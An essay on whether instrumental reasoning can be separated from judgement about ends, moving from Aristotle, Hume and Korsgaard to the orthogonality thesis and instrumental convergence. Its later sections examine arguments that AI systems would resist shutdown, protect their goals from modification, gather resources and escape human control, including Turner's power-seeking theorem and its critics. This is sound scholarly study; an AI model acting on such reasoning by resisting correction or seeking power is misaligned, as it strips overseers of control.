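He is clever, and because his target is bad, his cleverness is knavery. Aristotle would probably not say that the man deliberates well even about the particular end of getting money, because in chapter 5 he credits people with practical wisdom in a particular respect only when they calculate well towards some *good* end. But he would not deny that the man is good at planning, since he says that such people will, in a sense, have deliberated correctly.

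How we read Aristotle's obscure remark about the middle term matters if we change the story so that the stranger tells the same lies but gives all the money to the doctor's clinic. His goal is now good. He still fails the condition on manner if Aristotle meant that the means must be decent, but he may pass it if Aristotle meant only that the premises must be true, because his beliefs about the donors are accurate. Irwin would then need another reason to deny that the stranger deliberated well, such as that nobody lives well by cheating his neighbours.

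In the original story, the fraudster would reject Aristotle's claim that he has got himself a great evil, because he wanted a house by the sea and now he has one. Aristotle has to reply that the man is mistaken about what living well is, and that his vice keeps him from seeing the mistake. More careful planning would not help him see it, because all his planning starts from the aim of getting the money. An accomplice who shared that aim could check every step of the plan without finding the error.

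## Whether instrumental reasoning can be separated from ends

A fraudster's accomplice could check every step of the plan without asking whether anyone should carry it out. This suggests that skill in reaching ends is separate from judgement about ends, and Aristotle's notion of cleverness suggests the same. Many modern philosophers have agreed, and a well-known argument about the dangers of AI relies on this separation. Others think that reasoning about means always depends on some view of what is worth pursuing.

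People who debate this are often answering different questions, because "separate" can mean at least three things:

- **Description:** can we say what skill at reaching ends consists in without saying which ends are good?
- **Assessment:** can we judge how well someone reasons about means without judging the ends?
- **Possession:** can a person, animal or machine have the skill while lacking good judgement about ends, and could someone build such a machine?

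It may be possible to describe instrumental reasoning separately from ends even if it can't exist without them. Similarly, we can describe a bridge's strength without mentioning its weight, even though any strong bridge we build must weigh something.

### Hume on what reason contributes

The classic case for separation is in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume thought that reason either traces relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or discovers what causes what, and that neither moves anyone to act by itself. A merchant adds up his accounts with someone to learn what sum will pay his debt, and he would have no use for the total if he did not care about the debt.

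On this account, action starts when people expect pleasure or pain from something and so come to want or avoid it. The desire then spreads to whatever they find, by reasoning, to be a cause of that thing. The doctor wants her neighbours to be healthy, learns that the contaminated well is making them ill, and so wants it closed. A man who sells fever tonic could learn the same fact by the same reasoning and want the well left open. Hume concluded that reason "is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions".

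He also denied that reason can restrain a desire, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reason supplies none. When people say that reason has overcome passion, he thought, a calm desire has overcome a violent one. Calm desires such as benevolence and the love of life cause so little feeling that people mistake them for reason. If the doctor feels like throwing a stone through the council's window but writes a polite letter instead, on Hume's view it is her concern for the town that restrains her, even if she credits her reason.

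For Hume, skill at reaching ends consists largely in knowing what causes what, and the ends come from desire.

### One procedure for any preferences

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice under uncertainty, makes the separation more exact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some people take it to contain, or simply to be, a theory of instrumental rationality. The agent supplies two things, a probability for each outcome of each action and a number, called a utility, for how much it values each outcome. The expected utility of an action *a* is then:

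*EU*(*a*) = Σ *P*(*o* | *a*) × *U*(*o*)

Here *o* is an outcome, and the sum covers all possible outcomes. The agent chooses the action with the highest total. The procedure requires consistent preferences, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, but A, B and C can be anything.

Suppose the doctor and the tonic seller are both considering the survey and the petition. They agree on how likely each option is to get the well closed, and they agree that the council has a one-in-ten chance of closing it anyway. The doctor would give ten weeks' work to have the well closed, and the seller would give ten weeks' work to keep it open.

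| Action | Chance that the well closes | Weeks of work | Value to the doctor | Value to the seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 0.9 | 3 | 9 − 3 = 6 | 1 − 3 = −2 |
| Petition | 0.6 | 0.5 | 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 | 4 − 0.5 = 3.5 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

The doctor should do the survey, and the seller should do nothing. A clerk with no opinion about the well could work out both answers from the same probabilities and the same rule.

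In a passage Sylvan quotes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality*, Kolnai described a similar division of labour in medicine. A physician looking for a cure recalls what he knows, consults textbooks and compares how well different treatments have worked. A consultant with no responsibility for the decision could do all of this for him, so Kolnai concluded that the work is theoretical and not really deliberation. *The Self-Sufficiency of Instrumental Reason*, which defends Kant's view of instrumental reason, likewise treats how to achieve something as a theoretical question about what is the case.

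If the ends are definite, we can describe skill in instrumental reasoning without evaluating those ends. But the clerk could begin only after someone had assigned a number to each outcome.

### Vague ends and definite objectives

The doctor's end is the health of the town, and she cannot put numbers on outcomes until she has specified what that health consists in. If Wiggins is right that one cannot look for means before then, she cannot be good at finding means to the town's health unless she can also specify it. Skill in finding means would then draw on judgement about ends.

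The argument from vagueness does not apply to a program whose goal is fully specified. The block-stacking program has the goal of getting A on B and B on C, and every arrangement of the blocks either meets that goal or does not. A program that finds the three-move solution plans better than one that takes five moves, and neither needs information about the tower's purpose. The programmer did have to choose the goal and make it definite, but did so before the planning began.

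Instrumental reasoning can therefore still be described separately from judgement about ends. The argument shows only that agents who have to make their own ends definite cannot reason instrumentally without some judgement about ends, which may be bad judgement. Suppose a colleague of the doctor's decides that a healthy town is one with few recorded fevers, and then skilfully persuades people not to report them. He has made his end definite enough to plan for and is good at finding means to it, but he is wrong about what to aim at.

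For people, though, reasoning about means is hard to separate from reasoning about ends in practice. The doctor may find that the cheapest way to close the well would leave six farms without water. Before she can judge whether this is a good means to a healthy town, she has to decide how much dry farms matter to the town's health, which she had never considered. A planner with a utility for every outcome would already have an answer. The doctor has to go back and forth between what she wants and how to get it, and someone who was bad at working out what she wants would keep getting stuck.

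### Whether Hume leaves anything to assess

We can see that the tonic seller's plan is a good one for him without approving of it. This looks like a judgement about his reasoning that doesn't take his end into account. People often cite Hume for the view that reason can judge means in this way but never ends.

Hume allowed that we can call a desire or emotion "unreasonable" when it rests on a false belief that something exists, or when it leads us to choose means that will not work because we are wrong about causes and effects. Otherwise, he thought, reason can neither justify nor condemn it. In his most famous example, it is not contrary to reason for a man to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on his finger.

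Hume then added that even in these two cases the judgement is unreasonable, not the passion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a driver who wants to get to Memphis and wrongly believes that a certain highway goes there. Hume would criticise the driver's belief about the road but not his intention to stay on it. He explained that beliefs represent things, and so can be true or false, while passions do not represent anything. He thought a man's anger no more refers to something else than his height does.

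Several philosophers, including Christine Korsgaard, infer that Hume recognised no norms of practical reason, for either means or ends. Setiya and others dispute this reading. If this reading is right, Hume does not support the view that practical reason requires only taking the means to one's ends, because he did not think it requires even that.

Some ordinary cases are a problem for the sceptical position. In one of Broome's examples, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the open window is his only way out, but he sits on the sill and sings happily until the flames reach him. He has no false beliefs, yet his reasoning about means has plainly gone wrong. The driver, by contrast, has a false belief but intends what he believes is necessary to reach Memphis, so he is not irrational about means.

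A follower of Hume could say that the singer must have wanted to sing more than he wanted to live. In that case his reasoning didn't fail, because he was doing what he most wanted. But we could say the same about anybody who seems not to take the means to an end.

### Korsgaard's argument

Korsgaard (2008), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, a chapter first published in 1997, argues that reason can require people to take the means to their ends only if it also requires them to have certain ends. Part of her case turns on whether anyone could violate such a requirement. We can set it out in five steps:

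1. A requirement can guide people only if they are able to violate it.
2. To violate the requirement to take the means to one's ends, a person must have an end and fail to pursue it.
3. If there are no norms for ends, a person's end is just what she wants most, and what she wants most is whatever she actually pursues.
4. So if she does not take the means to something, it was not her end.
5. So nobody could ever violate the requirement, which means that it is not a requirement at all.

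If the argument works, anyone who assesses reasoning about means has to rely on norms for ends. Someone who rejects every requirement except the instrumental one would then have to give up that one too.

Step 3 is the weak point, because someone can intend an end without acting on it. Raz says that if he does not reach for the glass on his desk, drinking from it now can hardly be his end. Even then, he would want to know whether he felt any conflict or guilt about not reaching for it. Most ends are less simple and show in many attitudes and actions over a long period. Suppose the doctor has told her brother that she will get the well closed, has kept her calendar free for the council's meetings and is annoyed with herself every evening for not starting the survey. This is evidence that she intends to close the well, although she is doing nothing about it. We can accept that evidence without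 saying that closing the well is good or that she ought to want it. The fraudster could fail in the same way if he kept putting off buying his ticket out of town.

The same problem comes up in decision theory. Suppose the doctor would choose the clinic over the well, the well over a school, and the school over the clinic. Her preferences seem inconsistent. But she might say that choosing the school when she could have had the clinic is a different outcome from choosing it when she could have had the well. If every such difference counts, no set of choices is inconsistent. Broome has argued that we can rule this out only by saying which differences it is rational to care about, which would be a norm for ends. One could reply, as with Korsgaard's step 3, that the relevant differences are the ones she does care about, and that we can learn these from what she says and does on other occasions.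 This reply preserves the test of consistency, but makes it depend on her being honest and knowing her own mind.

Korsgaard could grant that people are able to violate the requirement and still ask why they should comply with it. The doctor's calendar and bad temper show that she is divided, but not that she ought to do anything about it. Korsgaard answers that to will an end is to commit oneself to it. Wallace (2001) explains that, on this view, a person who chooses something accepts a "law" specifying which features of her circumstances give her reason to do it. Korsgaard holds that this also commits the person to the moral law, and Wallace calls the approach extremely ambitious.

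The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports two objections to Korsgaard. She thinks that people who will an end must see something good in it, but weak-willed people sometimes pursue ends in which they see nothing good, and they can still be rational or irrational about the means. She also argues that people who always let timidity, idleness or depression stop them never really will anything, and so are not agents. This would give the doctor a reason not to fail too often, but not a reason to do this particular survey, since she could skip it and remain an agent.

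*Against All Reason?* goes further and doubts that reason contains any general norm for taking means. The paper argues that people must be able to violate such a norm, and that it must be reasonable to expect them to comply with it. It finds that some interpretations meet the first condition and some meet the second, but none meets both. For example, if having an end means being wholeheartedly set on it, it is fair to expect people to comply, but hard to see how anyone could fail to. If it only means having once decided on something, people can certainly fail, but it may be unreasonable to expect them to carry out a foolish decision. The paper proposes instead that each desire for an end creates its own requirement to pursue the means.

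We can still judge the survey as a way of getting the well closed, and notice that the doctor's attitudes do not fit together. Korsgaard's argument has more force against the view that such judgements could be the whole of practical reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simpler argument against that view. If the only truth about reasons were that they pass from ends to means, nobody would have a reason to do anything, because there would be no reasons to pass on. We can assess means apart from ends, but the assessment does not establish what the agent should do unless she has some reason for the end.

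### Two ways of denying that it stands alone

Raz rejects the separation for a different reason. He thinks no special standards apply to reasoning about means. A teacher who believes she ought to care how well she teaches, but doesn't care, is weak-willed about an end. A teacher who does care and believes detailed comments on essays are essential to good teaching, but never writes any, is weak-willed about a means. Raz thinks both fall short of the same standard. Chronic indecision can also keep people from adopting an end they can see they should adopt, as well as from pursuing one they have. "Instrumental irrationality" is therefore a general fault that occurs in the pursuit of means.

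He also thinks that having an end changes a person's reasons only if the end is worth having. Running a marathon today means much more to someone who is trying to run one every day in August than to someone who is merely curious what it feels like. But if the project were worthless, he says, it could not strengthen the first runner's reason to run. On this view, we cannot fully assess what she has reason to do today without assessing her project.

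Raz's examples show that one fault can spoil the choice of both ends and means, but not that every fault does. Someone who always underestimates how long things take could choose her ends very well, but her plans would keep failing. Raz would probably treat this as a mistaken belief or a lack of skill, just as he says that people who drop things or confuse left with right are not irrational. That seems fair, but it means that much of what makes someone effective lies outside what he calls rationality. We can assess that part separately from the person's ends, even if he is right about the rest.

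Sylvan disagrees with Raz about what is wrong with the idea of instrumental rationality. Raz explains failures to take the means to one's ends by standards that apply to all practical reasoning, and he accepts that people have instrumental reasons. Sylvan thinks that practical reasoning has a detailed structure of its own, but that relations between means and ends are the wrong way to describe it. Sylvan is also suspicious of instrumental reasons.

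Much of Sylvan's case depends on a narrow sense of "means". In that sense, instrumental reasoning starts from an intention to bring something about and a belief that some action would help, and it ends in an intention to do the action *because* it would help. Sylvan argues that little of what people do fits this pattern. When someone builds a toy house, laying each block is part of building it rather than a means to the house. Buying the blocks is a precondition, as going to the park is a precondition of flying a kite there. Knocking before entering a friend's room is what respecting the friend's privacy consists of on that occasion, not a way to produce a quantity of respect.

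In the broader sense that includes parts and preconditions, all of these are means, so the disagreement is partly about the word "means". But Sylvan also claims that people who really do treat their own actions as mere means are alienated from them, as when someone does factory work only for the wages. Eating each bite of a sandwich as a means to finishing it would be joyless. Sylvan assumes that rationality could not require such an attitude, and concludes that there is no instrumental requirement.

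This shows that a life made up only of such actions would be bad, but perhaps not that anything is wrong with the worker's reasoning. If she needs the money and no better job is available, going to the factory is sensible, even if she hates every minute.

Another of Sylvan's arguments assumes that being rational always makes a state of mind better in some way. Linda Zagzebski observed that a good cup of coffee is no better for having come from a reliable machine. Similarly, Sylvan argues, an intention gains no value of its own just from serving an end, so serving an end cannot be what makes it rational. Anyone who agrees with Kolodny that coherence need not be worth anything on a particular occasion will reject Sylvan's assumption.

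Sylvan would replace the notions of means and ends with that of acting *for the sake of* something. The doctor writes letters for the sake of her neighbours' health, and the letters share in the meaning of that larger concern. This is an attractive description of her, but if she writes only to people who have no money, she is making a mistake that her devotion to the town does not correct. Sylvan can place this mistake among the doctor's ordinary beliefs about what her actions will do, which is close to Hume's view. Even if there is no separate *norm* for means, we can still judge whether the letters are likely to work.

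### The orthogonality thesis

A further question is whether anything could have this skill without good judgement about ends, and much of the debate about it concerns machines. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, answered it with the **orthogonality thesis**, which holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. He pictures intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes of a graph, where nearly every point represents a possible agent. A machine might be extremely intelligent and want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculate the digits of pi, or make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal like these than one with human values.

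He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at "prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He allows some exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent one that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. An agent may also need some intelligence to connect its goals with its decisions, because otherwise it could hardly count as having goals.

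Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire supports the orthogonality thesis, because it implies that learning more will not by itself give a machine better goals. But Bostrom points out that the thesis does not depend on Hume's view. Even if some beliefs can motivate by themselves, a strong enough desire might override them, or a very intelligent machine might never acquire them. It might also be possible to build a powerful machine so unlike us that it has nothing we would recognise as beliefs or desires.

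Bostrom also tries to keep the thesis separate from disputes about whether an agent's preferences are rational. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to anything that will happen to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit considered this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because the man could still be excellent at planning, and Bostrom wants to know what such an agent would do.

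Some critics reply that moral truths may motivate anyone who understands them. If so, and if a sufficiently intelligent machine would come to understand them, many of the combinations of high intelligence and final goals that Bostrom's thesis allows would be impossible. He answers that the machine might plan perfectly and still lack some other faculty needed to fully understand moral facts. This answer protects the thesis by limiting it to planning ability. It leaves open whether a machine with every human intellectual ability could still want only paperclips.

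Another objection is that greater intelligence might change what an agent wants. If a treatment made a drug addict far more intelligent, we could not assume that he would crave the drug as much as before. That is true, but the thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not whether an agent's goals stay the same as its intelligence grows. Critics also find it hard to imagine means-ends reasoning without any desire. This would show that a planner needs some goal, but not that the goal must be good.

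Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis concerns only what is logically possible, which makes it easier to defend. He adds that it might be very difficult to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, even if we knew how to make it intelligent. We therefore cannot use the thesis to predict which goals the machines people build are likely to have.

Other animals seem to provide a modest example of instrumental skill without judgement about ends. Raz accepts that members of many species pursue ends, try different ways of reaching them, and try again when they fail, although they cannot reason about which ends to have. But he warns against thinking of a human being as one of these animals plus an extra ability, because people deliberate even about eating and finding shelter, and this changes how they do both. If he is right, a machine that gained the ability to reflect on its goals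 might also change how it reasoned about means. It might equally decide, after reflection, to keep a goal such as making more paperclips.

### The debate about intelligent machines

In *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022), Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that "intelligence" can mean skill at finding means to an end, but they doubt that this sense is enough for the usual argument about AI risk. The argument combines the orthogonality thesis with the claim that AI may become superintelligent and escape human control. Müller and Cannon think the second claim requires *general* intelligence of the kind people have, while the orthogonality thesis requires only *instrumental* intelligence. They say the argument is invalid if the word changes meaning between the premises, and that at least one premise is false if it doesn't.

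They are right that the argument must use one meaning throughout. But it might succeed with the instrumental meaning, if skill at predicting and planning in many areas were enough to escape control. The fraudster shows on a small scale that someone can outwit a whole town without questioning his aim. Their objection therefore challenges what people infer from the claim about possession, not the claim itself. They also accept that a purely instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

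Steve Petersen takes up the argument from vagueness in *Superintelligence as Superethical* (2017). Goals such as looking after human beings seem too abstract for anyone to program in full, so a machine would have to learn them, and in doing so it would in effect be reasoning about its own final goals. Petersen adds that a superintelligent machine would see that there is no sharp line between one agent's goals and another's, and that its reasoning could therefore become ethical.

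His argument applies to some possible machines and not to others. A machine that calculates the digits of pi has a goal nearly as definite as the block-stacking program's, and no obvious need to learn what its goal means. For a machine with a vague goal, much depends on what guides it in making the goal definite. The doctor tests her account of health against her other convictions, which already include respect for her neighbours. A machine that began with different convictions might arrive at an equally coherent account that left the neighbours out. Petersen claims only that things *could* go well, which is reasonable and compatible with the orthogonality thesis as Bostrom states it.

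The Gradient's *After Orthogonality*, a 2026 essay by Peli Grietzer, questions whether rational agents should have final goals. It argues that rational people fit their actions into practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, rather than directing them at goals. A practice includes actions, habits, standards and resources. In a healthy practice, good work tends to lead to more good work. The essay sums this up as "promote x x-ingly". A good mathematician promotes mathematics by doing it well, and someone who cares about kindness tries to spread it kindly.

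The essay draws on the mathematician Terence Tao's account of good mathematics. Tao lists many qualities that mathematics can have, such as elegance and rigour, and observes that work with one of these tends to lead to work with others. He suggests that the best work belongs to a larger story that continues to unfold. Grietzer argues that dividing this into a final goal and a set of means would be artificial. On learning that freedom promotes comfort, health and long life, someone who thinks in terms of goals may decide that freedom was only ever a means to them, while someone who thinks in terms of practices takes this as evidence that freedom is valuable in itself. This would explain why people who defend research in quantum physics often mention its applications without meaning that only the applications matter.

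If this is right, some skills at reaching ends cannot be described apart from those ends. We cannot say what it is to promote mathematics mathematically without saying something about what good mathematics is. But this is not true of every skill, and Grietzer allows that agents that simply optimise for a goal may also be a natural type. The essay therefore leaves the orthogonality thesis mostly intact as a claim about what is possible. It mainly proposes that people build AI systems of the other type.

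The proposal would matter most when a system needed resources. An AI system with the final goal of advancing mathematics might find that taking over the planet would give it more computing power. Grietzer suggests that a system devoted to mathematics as a practice would plausibly not count this as a mathematical thing to do. He admits that the question is not simple, since mathematicians do need offices and salaries, so he pairs each practice with a "support practice" for gathering resources, with its own standards. The doctor, for example, raises money for the clinic by writing honest letters, and she would think it a betrayal of her work to threaten her patients for it.

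However, the formula does not settle which practices are worth supporting. Two feuding families also promote their feud in its own manner, since each act of revenge gives the other side a reason for the next, and over the years both families may become very good at feuding.

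## Instrumental convergence: the same subordinate ends for different final goals

If the orthogonality thesis is right, we can infer very little about a machine's final goal from its intelligence, but we might still be able to predict some of its subordinate ends. The doctor, the tonic seller and the fraudster want different things, but all three need money, and someone who knew nothing about their aims could have guessed that. **Instrumental convergence** is the claim that some subordinate ends are useful for a wide range of final goals, and that many different agents are therefore likely to pursue them.

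### Where the idea comes from

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost all goal-seeking AI systems would develop certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. Such a system would study and improve its own workings, clarify its goals and protect them from modification, guard itself against harm, and gather resources and use them efficiently. Self-Aware Systems' *AGI 08 Talk The Basic AI Drives* (2009), a record of his talk, illustrates the need for clear goals with a program that plays both chess and checkers. Before each action the program has to decide how much each game matters to it, and a utility function would settle that.

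Bostrom stated the idea as a thesis in 2012. He wrote that several subordinate ends would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and inferred that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. For example, most people don't feel a drive to file a tax return, even though filing spares them trouble that would interfere with their other ends.

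### Why each end would be useful

Bostrom's candidates for subordinate ends that serve many final goals are survival, keeping one's final goals, better cognition, better technology, and acquiring resources. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Self-Aware Systems, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many games of chess as possible against good players. All five would help the robot, even though its goal sounds harmless.

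The robot can win games next year only if it is still running, so it has a reason to avoid being scrapped even if it places no value on its own existence. This reasoning assumes that its goal extends into the future and that its survival would help achieve that goal. If it could build a better player to replace itself, it might have no reason to survive. Bostrom adds that software that can easily copy itself may place no value on what happens to any particular copy.

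If the robot's owner turned it into a checkers player, it would win fewer games of chess, so by its present goal the change would be a loss. The argument covers only final goals, because an intelligent agent often changes its subordinate ends, as the doctor did when the petition failed. Bostrom also describes cases in which an agent might change a final goal deliberately:

- It might come to value keeping its promises for their own sake, and let others verify this, so that they would trust it in a deal.
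- Others might care what its goals are, and it might want to please or frustrate them.
- It might have the final goal of becoming a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.
- Part of its goal might take up a lot of memory and almost never affect a decision.

Better cognition would help the robot find stronger moves and more opponents. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, argues more exactly that free information cannot reduce an agent's options, because the agent can ignore it and do what it would have done anyway. This is closely related to I. J. Good's 1966 theorem that free information never has negative value for an agent that maximises expected utility. Information is rarely free, though. The doctor's survey, for example, takes her three weeks.

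Better technology would let the robot get more computation out of the same electricity, and more electricity would let it run more computers. Money, energy and materials are useful for so many projects that an agent can want them before it knows what it will do with them. But a robot that only wanted to win a single game on Friday would have little use for a second power station, so the need for resources has limits.

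Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal. If promoting a goal means making it more likely, we have to say what alternative we are comparing it with. Spending a month raising money makes the doctor's clinic more likely than doing nothing would, but perhaps less likely than spending that month with a rich benefactor.

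### A choice between one outcome and two

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) replaced these informal arguments with a theorem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. A small example shows the idea. A machine can either switch itself off for good or move to a corridor, where it chooses between a library and a workshop and then stays there. Its goal concerns only where it ends up.

We do not know the machine's goal, so we give each of the three outcomes a random reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution. The chance of a tie is zero, and each outcome is equally likely to have the highest reward. The second move can lead to two of the outcomes, the library and the workshop, so it is best two times in three. With nine rooms off the corridor, it would be best nine times in ten.

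Turner and colleagues do not need the rewards to be independent. They take any assignment of rewards to outcomes and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the outcomes. Suppose being off is worth 3 to the machine and each room is worth 0. The machine should then switch itself off. If the 3 is moved to either of the two rooms, the machine should take the corridor instead. Their theorem covers much more complicated environments. Suppose the futures open to an agent after one move include a relabelled copy of those open after another, and the agent cannot reach either set of futures by some other move. Then the first move is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled assignments as the second.

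They also define a measure of power, as the ability to achieve a range of goals:

POWER(*s*) = ((1 − *γ*) / *γ*) × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *s* is the agent's current state, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being there, and *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward it can collect from there on. The discount factor *γ*, between 0 and 1, is how much the agent values a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. The formula subtracts the current reward because the agent can no longer affect it, and the fraction at the front keeps the total from growing without limit as *γ* approaches 1. The average is over possible reward functions.

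Suppose rewards are distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. A machine that is permanently off has a POWER of 1/2, the average reward of a single state. A machine that can stay in its current state or move to a second state and stay there has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the higher of two rewards. If it can visit the second state but not remain there, its POWER is between these values and approaches 7/12 as *γ* approaches 1.

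The 2/3 in this calculation is an average reward, while the 2/3 in the corridor example was a probability. The two are equal only because the rewards are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. Another continuous distribution could change the average, but the corridor would still be the best choice two times in three.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem covers *optimal* policies, which always earn as much reward as possible, in environments with a finite number of states. "Most" goals means most ways of shuffling a given set of rewards among those states. The agent must also value future reward. If a machine counted only the reward from its next step, it would compare being off with standing in the corridor, and each would be best for half the goals.

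Turner and colleagues' theorem applies to optimal policies, and they leave extending their theory to learned policies to later work. A trained system may be far from optimal, and it may not be maximising any reward function, so we cannot use the theorem to work out how likely a particular trained system is to resist being switched off.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, questions whether we can learn much by counting states, even about a sophisticated agent. He imagines replacing the off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave. If four sleeping states replaced the single off state in the corridor example, a sleeping state would be best in four cases out of six. By this reasoning, designers could apparently make machines safe by adding more sleeping states.

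A defender of the theorem could say that no sensible agent would care which sheep it was counting. Thorstad sympathizes with this reply, but points out that it abandons the style of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. He is right that we have to decide which differences between states matter before we count them. A running machine can plausibly bring about more outcomes that differ in ways that might matter for its goals, but that is a claim about the world and about likely goals, and it does not follow from the theorem.

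Thorstad also objects to the shuffling. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping the two values would give him a criminal's preferences, but that does not show he could easily have had them. He adds that listing many more crimes he might commit would multiply the shuffles that favour crime without making him more dangerous. Similarly, if training usually gives machines roughly the goals their designers intend, the shuffled goals are a poor guide to how the machines will behave. The shuffled goals would be a better guide if training often went badly wrong, so the disagreement is partly about how reliable training is.

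### Whether random desires favour survival

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, used decision theory to test the instrumental convergence thesis on Sia, an imagined superintelligent agent with randomly selected desires. He found that she is biased towards choices that leave less to chance or keep more options open, and against changing her desires. By "bias" he means only that she is more likely to choose something than if she picked among her options at random. He did not find a bias that makes self-preservation more likely than not.

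This seems to conflict with the corridor example, in which the machine usually does better by staying on, but that example treats being off as a single outcome. In a comment on his paper, Gallow explains that Sia's desires also cover worlds in which she dies early or never exists. People can want to die, and he assumes that she could too. If the chess robot goes to the scrapyard, the world continues without it, and some goals will be better met in that world than in the one in which it survives.

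Tarsney's argument about survival offers a partial reply. A dead agent can do nothing further, so if a living agent could get the same result by doing nothing, surviving removes no options and usually adds some. The bias towards open choices that Gallow describes also favours survival. The argument fails when the agent cannot get the same result by staying alive, for example because it wants not to exist, or because its survival would provoke others to wreck its project. Survival is therefore a good means for a random agent insofar as it keeps choices open, which it does in many situations but not all.

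An agent can keep its options open without taking power from people. Thorstad reports that Gallow suggests disempowering humanity might close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

### When agents can be ranked by power

Tarsney asks whether power in general is a convergent goal. His agents make a series of choices, some with uncertain results, and maximise expected utility. He models ignorance about their final goals with a random utility function that favours no outcome in advance, rules out no goal, and almost certainly ranks some outcomes above others. In the simplest case, an agent gains power if it can still bring about every lottery over outcomes that it could before, and some new ones as well. An agent with such a utility function is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the gain extends the agent's range of lotteries in every direction,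 as a large sum of money might, the agent is almost certain to choose that position.

Gallow warned that such results are uninteresting if "power" just means the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up. Tarsney accepts that the results are elementary, but points out that they also imply that agents may take risks or make sacrifices to become more powerful.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be impossible to say which option gives an agent more power. Suppose there are four possible outcomes and the agent must choose between two abilities. *Blocking* lets it rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. *Boosting* lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving the others at 1/6 each.

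| Agent | Expected utility of blocking | Expected utility of boosting |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

One agent wants only to prevent a particular outcome, and another wants only to bring one about. We cannot predict which ability an agent will choose unless we know something about its goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power could avoid this problem.

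His results are more useful when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. Nearly every agent would want that chance, unless it was already likely to get what it wanted or would have to sacrifice a great deal. Convergence predicts much less in a world of many competing agents, where seeking power is risky and rules out a quiet life.

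An agent can have even absolute power, in Tarsney's sense, without taking power from others. He imagines friends ordering pizza who are so deferential that all of them would go along with any suggestion. Each friend then has complete control over the toppings without reducing anyone else's. Agents compete for power when they want different things and refuse to give way.

### Whether rational agents must keep their goals

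Gallow's results give some support to Bostrom's claim that agents will tend to keep their final goals. Southan, Ward and Semler reject this claim in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. Suppose the chess robot's owner offers on Monday to turn it into a checkers player from Tuesday, and it accepts. It still plays chess on Monday, so it has not failed at its goal, and when it stops on Tuesday, chess is no longer its goal. They conclude that the robot is never irrational about means. Their claim is only that instrumental rationality does not forbid agents from abandoning their goals, and they do not predict that agents will do so.

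An obvious objection is that the robot is irrational to accept the offer on Monday, because it still intends to win chess games on Tuesday and knows that it must refuse the offer to win them. Southan, Ward and Semler answer that an agent may set itself up to fail at a goal it will no longer have when the failure occurs. This answer seems weak, because means-end coherence concerns which attitudes an agent holds together at one time, whether or not it fails later. The robot's attitudes already conflict if it accepts while still intending to win on Tuesday.

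On the wide-scope reading of means-end coherence, an agent can become coherent by dropping an end. A robot that gives up the chess goal before accepting the offer can therefore be coherent, so coherence alone cannot guarantee that agents keep their goals.

What the robot will do depends on how it values the future. Suppose it wins ten games a day at whatever it plays.

| How the robot scores Monday and Tuesday | Accept | Refuse |
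|---|---|---|
| By its present chess goal, on both days | 10 | 20 |
| By whichever goal it has on each day | 20 | 20 |
| By its present chess goal, on Monday only | 10 | 10 |

Only the first method gives it a reason to refuse. With the second, it would have a reason to switch to noughts and crosses if it could win a thousand games of that a day. Bostrom's argument assumes the first method, which is the usual one in decision theory. Anyone applying the argument to a trained system has to show that the system values the future by the first method.

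### Being useful and being pursued

Thorstad finds two claims in Bostrom's thesis, which he calls Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The first is that certain things would increase an agent's chances of achieving its goals, and the second is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law.

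Arguments about AI catastrophe need a third claim, that agents will seek so much power that their success would permanently disempower humanity. Thorstad notes that most people want to be paid, far fewer would rob a bank, and very few want to rule the world. Evidence that an agent wants some power therefore doesn't show that it would seek enough to disempower humanity.

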